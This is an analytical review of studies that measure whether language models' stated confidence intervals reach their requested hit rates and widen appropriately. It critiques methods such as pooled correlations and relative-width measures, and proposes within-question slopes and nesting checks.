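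The theory also implies that merging several replies should raise the hit rate a great deal, since each window falls in a different place. The windows can start anywhere within the remaining share, 1 − β, and the lowest and highest of three random starting points are on average half of that share apart. A range covering three replies should therefore hit at the original rate plus (1 − β)/2. For GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals on the company accounts, this comes to 60%, but Bahaj and colleagues measured only 35.9% when they merged three such intervals. The predicted rates are also too high on the medical questions (79% predicted, 71% measured) and on MMLU (82% predicted, 76% measured).

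The perception tunnel can explain why hit rates are too low at high confidence levels, but not why they stay flat from 60% to 95%. The model's replies also seem to resemble each other more than random windows would.

### Newer models

The flat hit rates above come from small or old models. Most tests of newer models use a single confidence level, so they show how far the hit rate is from that level but not whether it rises when more confidence is requested.

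*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested eleven models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Capability affected this hit rate most, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. More reasoning effort widened the intervals relative to the estimates but had no significant effect on the hit rate across the reasoning models as a group.

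Hit rates were higher on *QuantSightBench*, where Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions and let them search news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Gemini's hit rate is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so its 11-point shortfall from 90% is not due to chance, though its lead over Grok 4 might be.

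The two tests differ in questions, prompts and requested levels, and a single model's hit rate can differ greatly between them. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals contained the true value for between 65% and 73% of the forecasting questions when it had a background text and no search tool. On the population statistics, its hit rate was 43%, even though the requested confidence level was higher. Hit rates also varied with the size of the true value. On *QuantSightBench*, most models hit more than 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, and less than 65% when it was above 100,000.

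Qin and Andriushchenko also compared the 80%, 90% and 95% levels for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three models had hit rates below the requested confidence at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. The models did not ignore the level, since they widened their intervals as it rose, but they widened them too little for their hit rates to keep up. This is the best evidence so far on how more capable models respond to the requested level.

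They report that the interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, calculated on logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate, improved at higher confidence levels. This is puzzling because the penalty for a miss is four times as large at 95% as at 80%. For the score to improve with wider intervals, the average miss distance would have to shrink by more than three quarters, which is hard to reconcile with hit rates that fell further below the requested level as that level rose. Using the same penalty at all three levels would also produce this pattern, so the improvement is weak evidence that the 95% intervals were better.

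*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests some of the latest models on data analysis. It uses artificial datasets with known causes and effects, each with a story about, for example, irrigation and soil erosion. Models had to estimate the size of an effect and give a 95% interval. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, produced 2,231 usable intervals over three runs, of which 39% contained the true value. GPT-6 Astra's hit rate was 46%. The overall hit rate fell from 79% when the models could observe every variable directly to 29% with the noisiest measurements.

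The models wrote code to calculate these intervals, usually with standard statistical methods, so the intervals are not quite the stated confidence that the other tests measure. A low hit rate may come from a method that leaves out measurement error rather than from a model's poor sense of what it knows.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various features affect an outcome such as a house price. The models gave a best guess and a standard deviation for each effect. The resulting 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true values. Each problem involved at most ten features, so one hit or miss changes the percentage by at least 10 points, but the spread is still too wide to rely on the stated uncertainty.

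### Correcting the intervals afterwards

A tester who has questions with known answers can use *conformal correction* to fix a model's hit rate. Epstein and colleagues set aside 500 such questions and measured how far each true value lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the value lay inside. To correct the 90% intervals, they found the value that about 90% of these distances did not exceed, then moved both bounds of every new interval outward by that amount. At least 90% of the corrected intervals should contain the true value, as long as the new questions are like the old ones. On FermiEval, the corrected hit rates came close to every requested level.

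This success doesn't show that the models understood the requested confidence level, because the researchers used that level to choose how far to widen the intervals. If a model answered "3 to 5" to every question at every level, conformal correction would still raise its hit rate to 90% by widening the range until enough true values fell inside. The guarantee holds for any starting intervals. A tester could check whether a model's own intervals contributed anything by applying the same correction to a constant guess and comparing the interval scores.

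Conformal correction reduced the interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%, averaged over three models. Epstein and colleagues' headline figure is 54%, probably close to the reduction at the 99% level because scores at that level make up 77% of the total across the three levels.

Adding a fixed distance works badly when some answers are percentages and others are salaries, so *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* scales the correction to each interval. It places the new bounds *q* times the original width above and below the model's estimate, with *q* typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes the new intervals as two to five times as wide, but by its own formula they are 2*q* times as wide, or four to ten times. The four-to-ten range is a better measure of how overconfident the original intervals were.

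Correcting intervals at high confidence levels also requires many questions with known answers. A 95% correction needs at least 19, so the 15 the paper recommends are too few to guarantee that level. A 99.8% correction needs at least 499.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

An interval can miss because it is too narrow around a reasonable estimate or because the estimate is far off. A simple way to tell these apart is to divide the distance between the true value and the middle of the interval by half the interval's width. If the interval is 3 to 5 and the true value is 6, the result is 2, so an interval twice as wide around the same centre would just have included the true value. If the true value were 40, the interval would have had to be 36 times as wide, and the problem would clearly be the estimate.

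Leban and colleagues sorted their 1,358 misses in a similar way. In 72.5% of them, the estimate was acceptable but the interval was too narrow, and it typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide. In 27.3%, the estimate was too far off, and the interval typically needed to be 7.1 times as wide. The estimate was too far off in none of the misses on the cleanest data and in 39% of those on the noisiest.

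The first figure depends on a generous definition of an acceptable estimate. In one example, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". Leban and colleagues count this estimate as acceptable, with a relative error of about 0.09, apparently because they divide the error by one plus the size of the effect. The usual relative error, which divides by the size of the effect alone, would be about 0.86. Wrong centres may therefore be more common than 27.3%, especially for small effects.

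Intervals were also centred on the wrong values in the tests without data analysis. On questions from an American health survey, the models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* gave a median estimate of 18.0% when the median true value was 40.3%. If the intervals were only too narrow, the true values would fall above and below them about equally often. Here the estimates tended to be too low, and a symmetric interval around 18% would have to extend below zero to reach 40%. Counting the misses above and below the intervals separately is an easy way to check for this kind of bias.

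Asking a model again and averaging its replies may not make the centre of its interval more accurate. Zou and Liu found that the errors in repeated replies had correlations between 0.93 and 0.99, even when the replies came from different companies' models. Averaging 20 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error arose because the models estimated the effect of each feature alone, whereas the regression measures its effect with the other features held fixed. Larger houses have more bathrooms, for instance, so an estimate that is about right for size alone includes some of the effect of bathrooms and can be wrong for the regression.

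FermiEval's scores suggest that many of the misses were also large. At the 99% level, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's score of 237.6 is penalty. Dividing by 200 gives an average miss distance of about 1.2 across all questions, or about 3.3 across the 36% that were misses. If the score counts powers of ten, as its main formula suggests, an average miss put the true answer more than a thousand times above or below the interval. A few enormous misses could account for much of that average, so the median would be more informative.

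If a model's intervals are centred far from the true answers, its hit rate can also stay flat even when it responds correctly to the requested level. Suppose a model correctly makes its intervals 1.9 times as wide when the level rises from 90% to 99.8%. This turns a miss that needed 1.5 times the width into a hit, but not one that needed seven times the width. If most of the misses needed far more width than the model added, the hit rate will barely move. The tester therefore has to measure the widths to find out whether the model widened its intervals as requested.

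## Does the interval widen when more confidence is requested?

Correlating requested confidence with interval width is an unreliable test for widening when the questions differ greatly in scale, because the correlation is close to zero even if the model widens every interval as it should.

Bahaj and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between interval width and the requested confidence level. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation. Their two models, two prompts and three question sets gave twelve correlations, all between −0.009 and 0.012. They concluded that interval width was unrelated to the requested level, and suggested that the models either did not understand confidence or could not adjust it on instruction. But a model that adjusted its intervals perfectly to the requested level could have had correlations about as small.

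### Why a pooled correlation misses the widening

Suppose a tester asks a model to estimate an average body weight and the population of a country. At 60% confidence, the model gives intervals 3 kilograms and 3 million people wide. At 95%, the intervals are 7 kilograms and 7 million people wide. Both have widened by the right amount for a normal distribution. In a single list of the four widths, however, the population widths are so much larger that they hide the change in the body-weight interval.

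The size of this effect follows from a simple model. Let each width be

width = *s* × *m*

where *s* is the question's scale, meaning how uncertain the model is about that quantity in its own units, and *m* is the normal multiplier for the requested level. The multiplier is 0.84 at 60%, 1.04 at 70%, 1.28 at 80%, 1.64 at 90% and 1.96 at 95%. This model responds perfectly, because every interval widens by a factor of 2.33 between 60% and 95%.

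Each question appears once at every level, so scale and level are unrelated. The covariance between level and width is then the average scale times the covariance between level and multiplier. The variance of the widths is larger than the multipliers alone would make it, because it also includes the differences between questions:

variance of width = (mean of *s*)² × [variance of *m* + *k*² × mean of *m*²]

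Here *k* is the standard deviation of the scales divided by their mean. For these five levels, the variance of *m* is 0.164 and the mean of *m*² is 1.994, about 12.2 times as large. The correlation is therefore

*r* = 0.98 / √(1 + 12.2 × *k*²)

The 0.98 is the correlation between the levels and the multipliers themselves. It is slightly below 1 because the multiplier rises faster at high levels.

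| Standard deviation of scales, relative to their mean (*k*) | Correlation for a perfectly responsive model |
|---|---|
| 0 (all scales equal) | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 0.009 |

*k* can reach 30 in a set of a thousand or more questions if one answer is in the billions and most are below a hundred.

Taking logarithms of the widths stops a few huge answers from dominating, but it doesn't remove the differences in scale between questions. If the scales typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of 20, even a perfectly responsive model would show a correlation of only about 0.10 between requested confidence and log width. Intervals therefore have to be compared within the same question.

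### How high the correlation could have gone

Bahaj and colleagues publish the scale of the answers in each question set, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on the correlation if we assume that a perfectly responsive model's interval widths are proportional to the size of the answer. If the largest answer makes up a share *f* of the sum of all *n* answers, *k*² is at least *n* × *f*² − 1, whatever the other answers are. For example, if one of 1,606 answers makes up half their sum, *k* is at least 20 and the correlation is at most 0.014.

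The table gives the ceiling for each question set and the models' actual correlations, first with the direct prompt and then with the step-by-step reasoning prompt.

| Questions | Ceiling for a perfectly responsive model | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | about 0.022 | −0.009, 0.003 | −0.002, −0.001 |
| Medical | about 0.009 | −0.005, 0.000 | 0.010, 0.012 |
| MMLU | about 0.014 | 0.003, −0.007 | −0.005, 0.002 |

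On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's correlations were as high as a perfectly responsive model's would have been. This doesn't show that it responded perfectly, because with scales this uneven, a single reply can produce a correlation of that size. The medical set has 2,058 questions, each asked at five confidence levels, which gives 10,290 intervals. If one interval requested at 95% were vastly wider than all the others combined, the correlation would be 0.012, regardless of how the model behaved on the other 10,289. If that interval were requested at 60% instead, the correlation would be −0.015.

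Bahaj and colleagues also report an improvement from merging several of GPT-4o-mini's replies. They tried four ways of merging, which raised the correlation on the medical questions from 0.010 to between 0.011 and 0.013, but one or two enormous intervals could account for all of these values. The correlations in the main results also had standard deviations of up to 0.014 between runs, and most of those correlations were within 0.014 of zero.

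These ceilings depend on assumptions. If a model gave the largest answer exactly, with an interval of zero width, the correlation could be higher. Other large answers would lower it. The FinQA ceiling is the least restrictive of the three, so the near-zero correlations there are the most suggestive, but the true limit may be well below 0.022. The researchers may also have rescaled the widths before correlating them, in which case the ceilings would not apply. Their paper doesn't describe any rescaling, but it also doesn't link to code that would show whether they did it.

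So the published correlation could not have shown widening if it was there. This doesn't show that the models did widen their intervals.

An appendix to the same paper contains better evidence. It defines an interval's *relative width* as its width divided by the larger of its two bounds (ignoring minus signs), so an interval from 90 to 110 has a relative width of 20/110, or 0.18. Bahaj and colleagues show histograms of the average relative width but don't plot it against the requested confidence level. Each histogram seems to pool the averages for all five levels, since it contains more values than the ten runs alone would supply.

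If that reading is right, GPT-3.5-turbo's intervals hardly changed with the requested confidence level. On the medical questions with the reasoning prompt, its average relative widths were all between roughly 0.37 and 0.385. A model whose relative width was 0.38 on every question at the 80% level should have widened from about 0.27 at 60% to 0.53 at 95%. On MMLU with the same prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's averages were between about 0.275 and 0.295.

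GPT-4o-mini's average interval widths varied more, from about 0.225 to 0.325 on MMLU with the reasoning prompt. Its intervals may have widened somewhat when more confidence was requested, but the histograms don't show which average belongs to which confidence level, so the widest could equally belong to the lowest level. The conclusion that width didn't depend on the requested confidence is therefore fairly well supported for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the histograms don't settle the question for GPT-4o-mini.

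### Comparing each question with itself

A tester can avoid the scale problem by comparing a model's intervals for the same question at different confidence levels. The table shows a hypothetical model's replies to four questions.

| Quantity | Interval at 60% | Interval at 95% | Ratio of widths | 95% interval contains the 60% one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a bridge, metres | 900 to 1,100 | 800 to 1,200 | 2.0 | Yes |
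| Average body weight, kilograms | 84 to 88 | 81 to 91 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Company revenue, millions of dollars | 4,000 to 6,000 | 5,200 to 6,800 | 0.8 | No |
| Days in a leap year | 366 to 366 | 366 to 366 | Undefined | Identical |

The pooled correlation between requested confidence and interval width is −0.03 because the intervals for the revenue question, which are by far the widest, narrow as the requested confidence rises. But two of the three intervals that could widen did so by about the right amount.

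**The ratio of widths.** For each question, the tester divides the width at the higher level by the width at the lower level, then reports the median ratio. In the example it is 2.0, against the 2.33 that a normal distribution would give. The units cancel, so questions answered in kilograms and questions answered in dollars count equally. The tester should also report the spread of the ratios, because a median of 1.5 could come from a model that widens every interval by 50% or from one that doubles half of them and leaves the rest unchanged.

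**The share of questions whose intervals nest.** Statisticians call intervals *nested* if the one at the higher level contains all those at lower levels. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) calls nesting *strict* if, in addition, no two of the intervals are identical. Statistical procedures sometimes produce intervals that don't nest, which the statistician Crow, cited in the same paper, called theoretically permissible but "practically undesirable". The case for nesting is stronger when an interval expresses a belief. If someone has one fixed belief about a quantity and sets each interval so that the value is as likely to fall above it as below it, their 95% interval must contain their 60% interval.

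Checking whether the intervals nest can reveal a problem that the ratio of their widths misses. A model that gave 10 to 20 at 60% and 30 to 53 at 95% would have a ratio of 2.3, but the two intervals don't overlap. They can't both come from the same belief, so the model must have made a new estimate each time.

The tester should count only cases where the 95% interval strictly contains the 60% one, since a model that ignores the level and repeats the same interval would otherwise get a perfect result. Some intervals will also nest by luck, which the tester can allow for by counting how often the 60% interval strictly contains the 95% one. If the level makes no difference, the two cases should be about equally common.

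**The slope of log width.** This measure uses every level at once. The tester fits the equation

log(width) = *a* + *b* × log(*m*)

with a separate intercept *a* for each question and one slope *b* for all of them. Logarithms turn the question's scale from something that multiplies the width into something added to it, and the intercept absorbs it. A slope of 1 means that widths grow in proportion to the normal multiplier. A slope of 0 means that they don't respond, and a negative slope means that they shrink. To calculate *b* by hand, subtract each question's average from its log widths, do the same with the log multipliers, and fit a line through what remains.

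With only two confidence levels, the slope is the average log ratio divided by log 2.33. The three usable questions in the example have slopes of 0.82, 1.08 and −0.26, which average 0.55. The third question lowers the average more than it lowers the median ratio, and with only three questions neither is very reliable.

A slope below 1 does not always mean that the model widens its intervals too little, because the right amount of widening depends on the shape of the belief distribution. Someone who thinks all values between two limits are equally likely, and values outside them impossible, should widen their interval by a factor of only 1.58 between 60% and 95% confidence. This gives a slope of 0.54, almost the same as in the example. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, requires a factor of 3.27, or a slope of 1.40.

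Width needs a different measure when a quantity could be several times larger or smaller than the estimate. If a model's belief is normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.7, the difference between its upper and lower bounds should grow by a factor of 3.7, while the logarithm of their ratio should grow by the usual 2.33. FermiEval already uses the logarithmic measure because it asks for powers of ten. A slope clearly above 0 therefore shows that a model widens its intervals when more confidence is requested, but judging whether it widens them enough requires some idea of the shape of its belief distribution.

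### Zero widths and random variation

A width of zero has no logarithm, and nothing can be divided by it. FermiEval's prompt includes an instruction to give a zero-width interval, with the same number for both bounds, when a single power of ten is probable enough.

Dropping questions with zero-width intervals can discard real widening. A model that answers "3 to 3" at 60% and "2 to 4" at 95% has widened its interval as asked. Adding a small constant to every width avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but the slope then depends on the constant. Here, adding 0.01 gives a slope of 6.3, and adding 1 gives a slope of 1.3.

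It is better to count questions with zero-width intervals separately and report how many had zero width at both levels, only at the lower level, and only at the higher level. If the model responds to the requested confidence level, zero width only at the lower level should be more common than zero width only at the higher one. The tester can then calculate ratios and slopes on the remaining questions and report how many there are.

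The other complication is that replies vary randomly. If a model's intervals for the same prompt vary from 20 to 30 wide, a ratio of 1.5 between two levels on one question could be due to chance. To estimate the effect of chance, a tester can collect several replies per question at each level, say five, then randomly split the 80% replies into two groups and run the whole analysis as if one group came from 60% and the other from 95%. The slope should be close to zero, and its distance from zero over many random splits shows how much chance contributes.

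Averaging over many questions reveals even a weak response to the requested confidence level. Suppose the log widths of repeated replies to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical interval is about 1.6 times wider or narrower than the model's average. With 500 questions and one reply each at 60% and 95%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.04. A slope of 0.1 would be distinguishable from zero, although noise would hide it on any single question. If the model responds to the level on some questions and not on others, the standard error will be larger, so resampling whole questions is the safest way to estimate it.

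By comparison, a pooled correlation on the same data would depend mainly on random variation in the few questions with the largest answers.

### Indirect evidence from interval scores

Epstein and colleagues varied the requested level on FermiEval but published no widths. Their interval scores still contain some information about them, because the penalty for a miss is ten times as large at 99% as at 90%. If a model had simply repeated its 90% intervals, its score at 99% would have been

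10 × (score at 90%) − 9 × (average width)

This can never be more than ten times the 90% score, and any width at all makes it lower.

| | Score at 90% | Most it could score at 99% by repeating its 90% intervals | Actual score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 | 309.6 | 321.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.9 | 289.3 | 318.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 279.2 | 237.6 |

Lower scores are better, so Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast would have done better at 99% by repeating the intervals they gave at 90%. Widening their intervals around the same centres would have made their misses smaller. The average miss evidently did not shrink, which suggests that they widened them very little or that their estimates shifted between levels. A few extreme replies could also have produced differences this large, since large misses dominate the scores.

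By contrast, if GPT-4o-mini had repeated its 90% intervals at 99%, they would have had to average 4.6 powers of ten wide to produce its actual score. That seems too wide for a model that missed more than a third of the time. Its misses were probably smaller at 99% than at 90%, even though its hit rate hardly changed. Some widening would explain this, because a wider interval can come closer to the true value without reaching it, but so would better estimates or luck. Comparing the widths at the two levels would show which explanation is right.

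### People set a low standard

Teigen and Jørgensen found that people, too, widen their intervals only a little when asked for more confidence. The blog post that Mandelkern co-wrote calls this a standard finding, even when the requested confidence ranges from 50% to 99%. If a person's beliefs were normally distributed, their 99% interval would be 3.8 times as wide as their 50% interval.

People who give intervals as part of their job seem to have this problem too. Software professionals often have to state a minimum and maximum number of work-hours for a project, with a 90% chance that the actual figure falls between them. Jørgensen reports in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* that they tend to ignore the confidence level, although managers use the intervals for planning and budgeting.

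Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up the same habit. But that text also includes many statistical results in which 95% intervals are wider than 80% ones because a formula produced them. We therefore can't predict how a model will behave from the human findings alone.

### Newer models widen their intervals

The clearest evidence that models respond to the requested confidence level comes from Qin and Andriushchenko, who compared intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all widened their intervals as the level rose, which a model that ignored the level could have done only by chance. The relative widths for GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that it behaved differently.

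How much the intervals widen is less certain. If a model's beliefs were normally distributed, its 95% intervals would be 1.53 times as wide as its 80% intervals. For a model with a slope of 0.5, they would be only 1.24 times as wide. The paper plots the widths but gives no ratios for individual questions, so it doesn't provide a slope.

Qin and Andriushchenko infer that the models widened their intervals too little, because hit rates fell further short of the requested confidence as it rose. If a model widened its intervals by the right proportion but made every one 70% as wide as it should be, its hit rates would be 63%, 75% and 83% at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, assuming normally distributed errors. The shortfall would then shrink from 17 points to 15 and then 12. Uniformly narrow intervals therefore wouldn't produce a growing shortfall, but too weak a response to the requested level would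 explain it.

Estimates that are far off would also explain why the shortfall grows with the requested confidence. Suppose that a quarter of a model's intervals are so badly placed that no reasonable widening would help, while the rest are perfectly calibrated. Its hit rates at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels would be 60%, 67.5% and about 71%. The shortfall would grow from 20 points to nearly 24, even though the model widened its intervals by exactly the right amount. Since large errors in the estimates are common in other tests, the models may respond to the requested level better than one would infer from their hit rates. Publishing the slope of log width for each model would separate the two explanations.

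The interval scores don't resolve this either, because they normally get worse as the confidence level rises. Gemini 3 Pro's score got worse at higher levels, unlike the other two models' scores, and Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that it widened its intervals less efficiently. The worsening alone doesn't indicate that its intervals responded less to the requested level.

These results are also limited to three models, one type of question and confidence levels only 15 percentage points apart. There are no comparable figures on whether these models would give suitably narrow intervals at 50% confidence.

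### What naming a level changes

Asking for a specific confidence level, rather than none, also makes a difference. The table gives the full results for the two models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested with and without a request for 90% confidence. Both models could search news articles before answering.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, no level named | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Hit rate, 90% named | 75.3% | 73.6% |
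| Interval score on logarithms, no level named | 11.44 | 10.71 |
| Interval score on logarithms, 90% named | 7.32 | 7.00 |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each difference in hit rate is about 2 points if the two sets of replies are independent. Both rises are more than three times that, so they are probably not due to chance.

Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the lower hit rates to models giving narrower intervals when the prompt names no confidence level. If the estimates stayed the same and their errors were normally distributed, intervals only about 15% wider would raise the hit rates by this much. GPT-5.4 would have needed to widen its intervals by a further 42% to reach a 90% hit rate.

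The interval scores improved by more than a third. For GPT-5.4, the fall of 4.12 points means the average miss became at least 36% smaller. Slightly wider intervals would not usually do that, so some very large misses probably disappeared too. A few unit errors in one set of replies could explain this. The experiment also did not hold the background text fixed, so the models might have searched differently when the prompt named a confidence level and made better estimates as a result.

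The result shows that models respond usefully to the phrase "90% prediction interval", but not that they use the number. The phrase could act as a general cue to be careful, in which case naming 50% would widen the intervals too. Adding a 50% request to the same experiment would test this. The intervals should usually be narrower at 50% than at 90% if the model uses the number, and about the same width if it responds only to the mention of a confidence level.

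## Does width follow how uncertain the answer is?

A tester can also hold the requested confidence level fixed and compare interval widths across questions. If a model's 90% intervals reflect its uncertainty, they should be wider for the quantities it estimates badly, and a user could then see which estimates to check first. A model can pass this test even if its intervals don't widen when more confidence is requested.

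### Wider intervals on harder sets of questions

Bahaj and colleagues found some sign of this with their *interval length score*, which averages the relative width over all the questions in a set:

interval length score = average of (*U* − *L*) / max(|*L*|, |*U*|)

With the direct prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average scores ranged from about 0.56 to 0.62 on the company accounts (FinQA), 0.40 to 0.50 on the medical questions, and 0.28 to 0.38 on the general-knowledge questions (MMLU). The order was the same for both models with both prompts, and the ranges for the three sets never overlapped. Hit rates were in the reverse order, lowest on FinQA and highest on MMLU. Bahaj and colleagues conclude that the models have some awareness of how hard a task is.

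This is weak evidence because it compares three sets of questions, not the questions within each set. A model could give every FinQA question a typical FinQA width, including the ones it answers well, and still produce this order. The three sets also differ in ways that affect the score but are unrelated to difficulty.

One is how often the intervals include zero. If both bounds are positive, the score can't exceed 1, however wide the interval is. If the interval runs from a negative number to a positive one, the score is always above 1 and can reach 2. For example, an estimate that a company's sales changed by between −1% and 3% scores 4/3, or 1.33. An interval from 49% to 53% is just as wide but scores 0.08. Company accounts often include losses and declines, so FinQA probably has more intervals that include zero than the other sets do. If only one in eight of GPT-4o-mini's FinQA intervals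 included zero, with an average score of 1.5, and the rest averaged 0.45 like its medical intervals, the overall score would be 0.58, about what Bahaj and colleagues measured.

Small whole numbers cause a different problem. If the answer is 3, a model can give "3 to 3", which scores 0, or "3 to 4", which scores 0.25, but nothing in between. A model that always allowed plus or minus one would score 0.5 when its estimate was 3 and 0.06 when it was 30. The size of the answers can therefore change the average score even if the model treats every question alike.

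Even if difficulty did affect the width of the models' intervals, the effect was far too small. With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's relative widths were only about 1.4 times as large on FinQA as on MMLU, although its intervals contained the true value 6% of the time on FinQA and 59% on MMLU.

### Dividing width and error by the same number

Qin and Andriushchenko looked for the same relation only on their forecasting questions. They defined an interval's relative width as its width divided by the true value, and its relative error as the distance from its midpoint to the true value, divided by the true value. Relative width rose with relative error in all eleven models, though much more clearly in some than in others. They take this as a sign that models adjust their intervals to the difficulty of the question.

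Dividing both quantities by the same number can by itself create such a relation. In the table, a hypothetical model gives the interval 80 to 120 for five different quantities.

| True value | Width | Width ÷ true value | Error of midpoint ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The width is always 40, so it carries no information about which estimates are bad. The correlation between the last two columns is still 0.90, because both are divided by the true value. When the true value is much smaller than the estimate, both columns become large. Comparing ranks instead of values only reduces the correlation to 0.6.

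The midpoint adds to the problem because it is often a poor substitute for the model's best estimate. Suppose a model's best estimate is 100, and its interval extends from ten times smaller to ten times larger. That interval is 10 to 1,000, and its midpoint is 505. With less uncertainty, the model might give 50 to 200, which has a midpoint of 125. If the true value is 100, the best estimate is exactly right in both cases, but the midpoint is off by 405 for the wide interval and by 25 for the narrow one. Intervals that are lopsided around the best estimate can therefore make width appear to follow error even when the estimates are equally good. Qin and Andriushchenko could have avoided this by using the median, which they also prompted for.

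The relation Qin and Andriushchenko found may still be real, but another of their results suggests that, if so, the intervals widen too little on harder questions. When models searched for news articles before answering, about 86% of the intervals they gave after one round of searching contained the true value, compared with 65% after five rounds. Qin and Andriushchenko think models searched longer when questions were harder. If the intervals had widened enough to match the difficulty, the percentage would have stayed the same. However, these figures pool all the models, so some of the drop could come from weaker models searching more.

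### Little relation between stated uncertainty and error

Renda and colleagues asked models for a whole probability distribution on each question about health, pay and company funding, so the standard deviation takes the place of interval width. They came to a less favourable conclusion, describing the relation between accuracy and confidence as consistently weak.

Each model's answers were ranked by stated uncertainty and by accuracy, and the two orders were compared. Stated uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy on the health questions, but not reliably on the questions about pay or company funding. How good a guide it was depended more on the subject than on the model.

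The good result on health may be partly due to the mix of quantities. The health questions cover 14 basic quantities, such as weight, cholesterol and disease rates, while the funding questions cover four and the pay questions one. An error of 5 is tiny for some of these quantities and impossible for a disease rate, which can't exceed 1. If the researchers ranked the answers in their original units, quantities measured in large numbers would tend to have both large standard deviations and large errors. That would produce a correlation even if the model couldn't tell which of its cholesterol estimates were worse. The pay questions avoid most of this problem, and the relation between standard deviation and error was poor on those questions.

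The standard deviations were also too small overall. For a normal distribution, 80% of true values should fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the estimate. For the best models, the range that held 80% of true values was about two standard deviations on health and pay, and about three on company funding. The researchers also compared the models with a simple statistical estimate made from five random samples of the real data. On company funding, the models stated less uncertainty than this baseline even though they were less accurate.

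The format the prompt requested for the distribution affected calibration but not accuracy. The reasoning model o4-mini was best calibrated when it gave the distribution's parameters directly, and GPT-4o when it gave percentiles. Renda and colleagues explain that in each case the better format was the one that led the model to state more uncertainty. This helps an overconfident model even if the added uncertainty isn't concentrated on its worst estimates. Doubling every standard deviation would also improve calibration, without changing how the estimates rank by uncertainty.

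### More reasoning and wider intervals

A model that reasons for longer might find more ways its estimate could be wrong. The nine reasoning models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* gave significantly wider intervals at higher reasoning effort (p = 0.001), but their hit rate did not change significantly (p = 0.25).

The models didn't answer the same questions at each level of effort, so we can't be sure that they widened their intervals by too little or on the wrong questions, though that is the simplest explanation. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, because it used up its allowance of 2,000 tokens before replying, but it answered all of them at high effort. Gemini 3 Pro went from 21.5% invalid replies to none. Both models had larger typical errors at high effort, probably because they were now answering harder questions as well. DeepSeek-Reasoner's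 median error rose from 5.9% to 24.2%. If a model gives wider intervals on hard questions, its average width would then rise even if reasoning had no effect on any single interval. Comparing only the questions that a model answered at every level would show whether reasoning itself changed the widths.

Qin and Andriushchenko got somewhat better results from extra reasoning when they gave models a fixed background text and asked for 90% intervals.

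| | Hit rate, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not tested | 65.0% |

Each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the rise for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Its interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74, so the extra hits did not come only from making the intervals too wide. Without the widths, we can't tell whether its intervals became wider or its estimates became better.

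### Testing within one type of question

Asking for the same kind of quantity in every question mostly removes the problems with mixed units and shared denominators. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, which tested seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models saw between 30 and 1,000 molecules with measured values, then predicted the value for a new one and gave a standard deviation. The prompt specified that the measured value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time, so each answer amounts to a point estimate with a 68% interval.

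Each test covered one property, such as how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and used 150 molecules. On the three properties whose values the models had apparently not memorised, the rank correlation between the stated standard deviation and the size of the error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and at most 0.46. Each correlation is uncertain by about 0.15 either way. Statistical methods trained on the same molecules did about as well.

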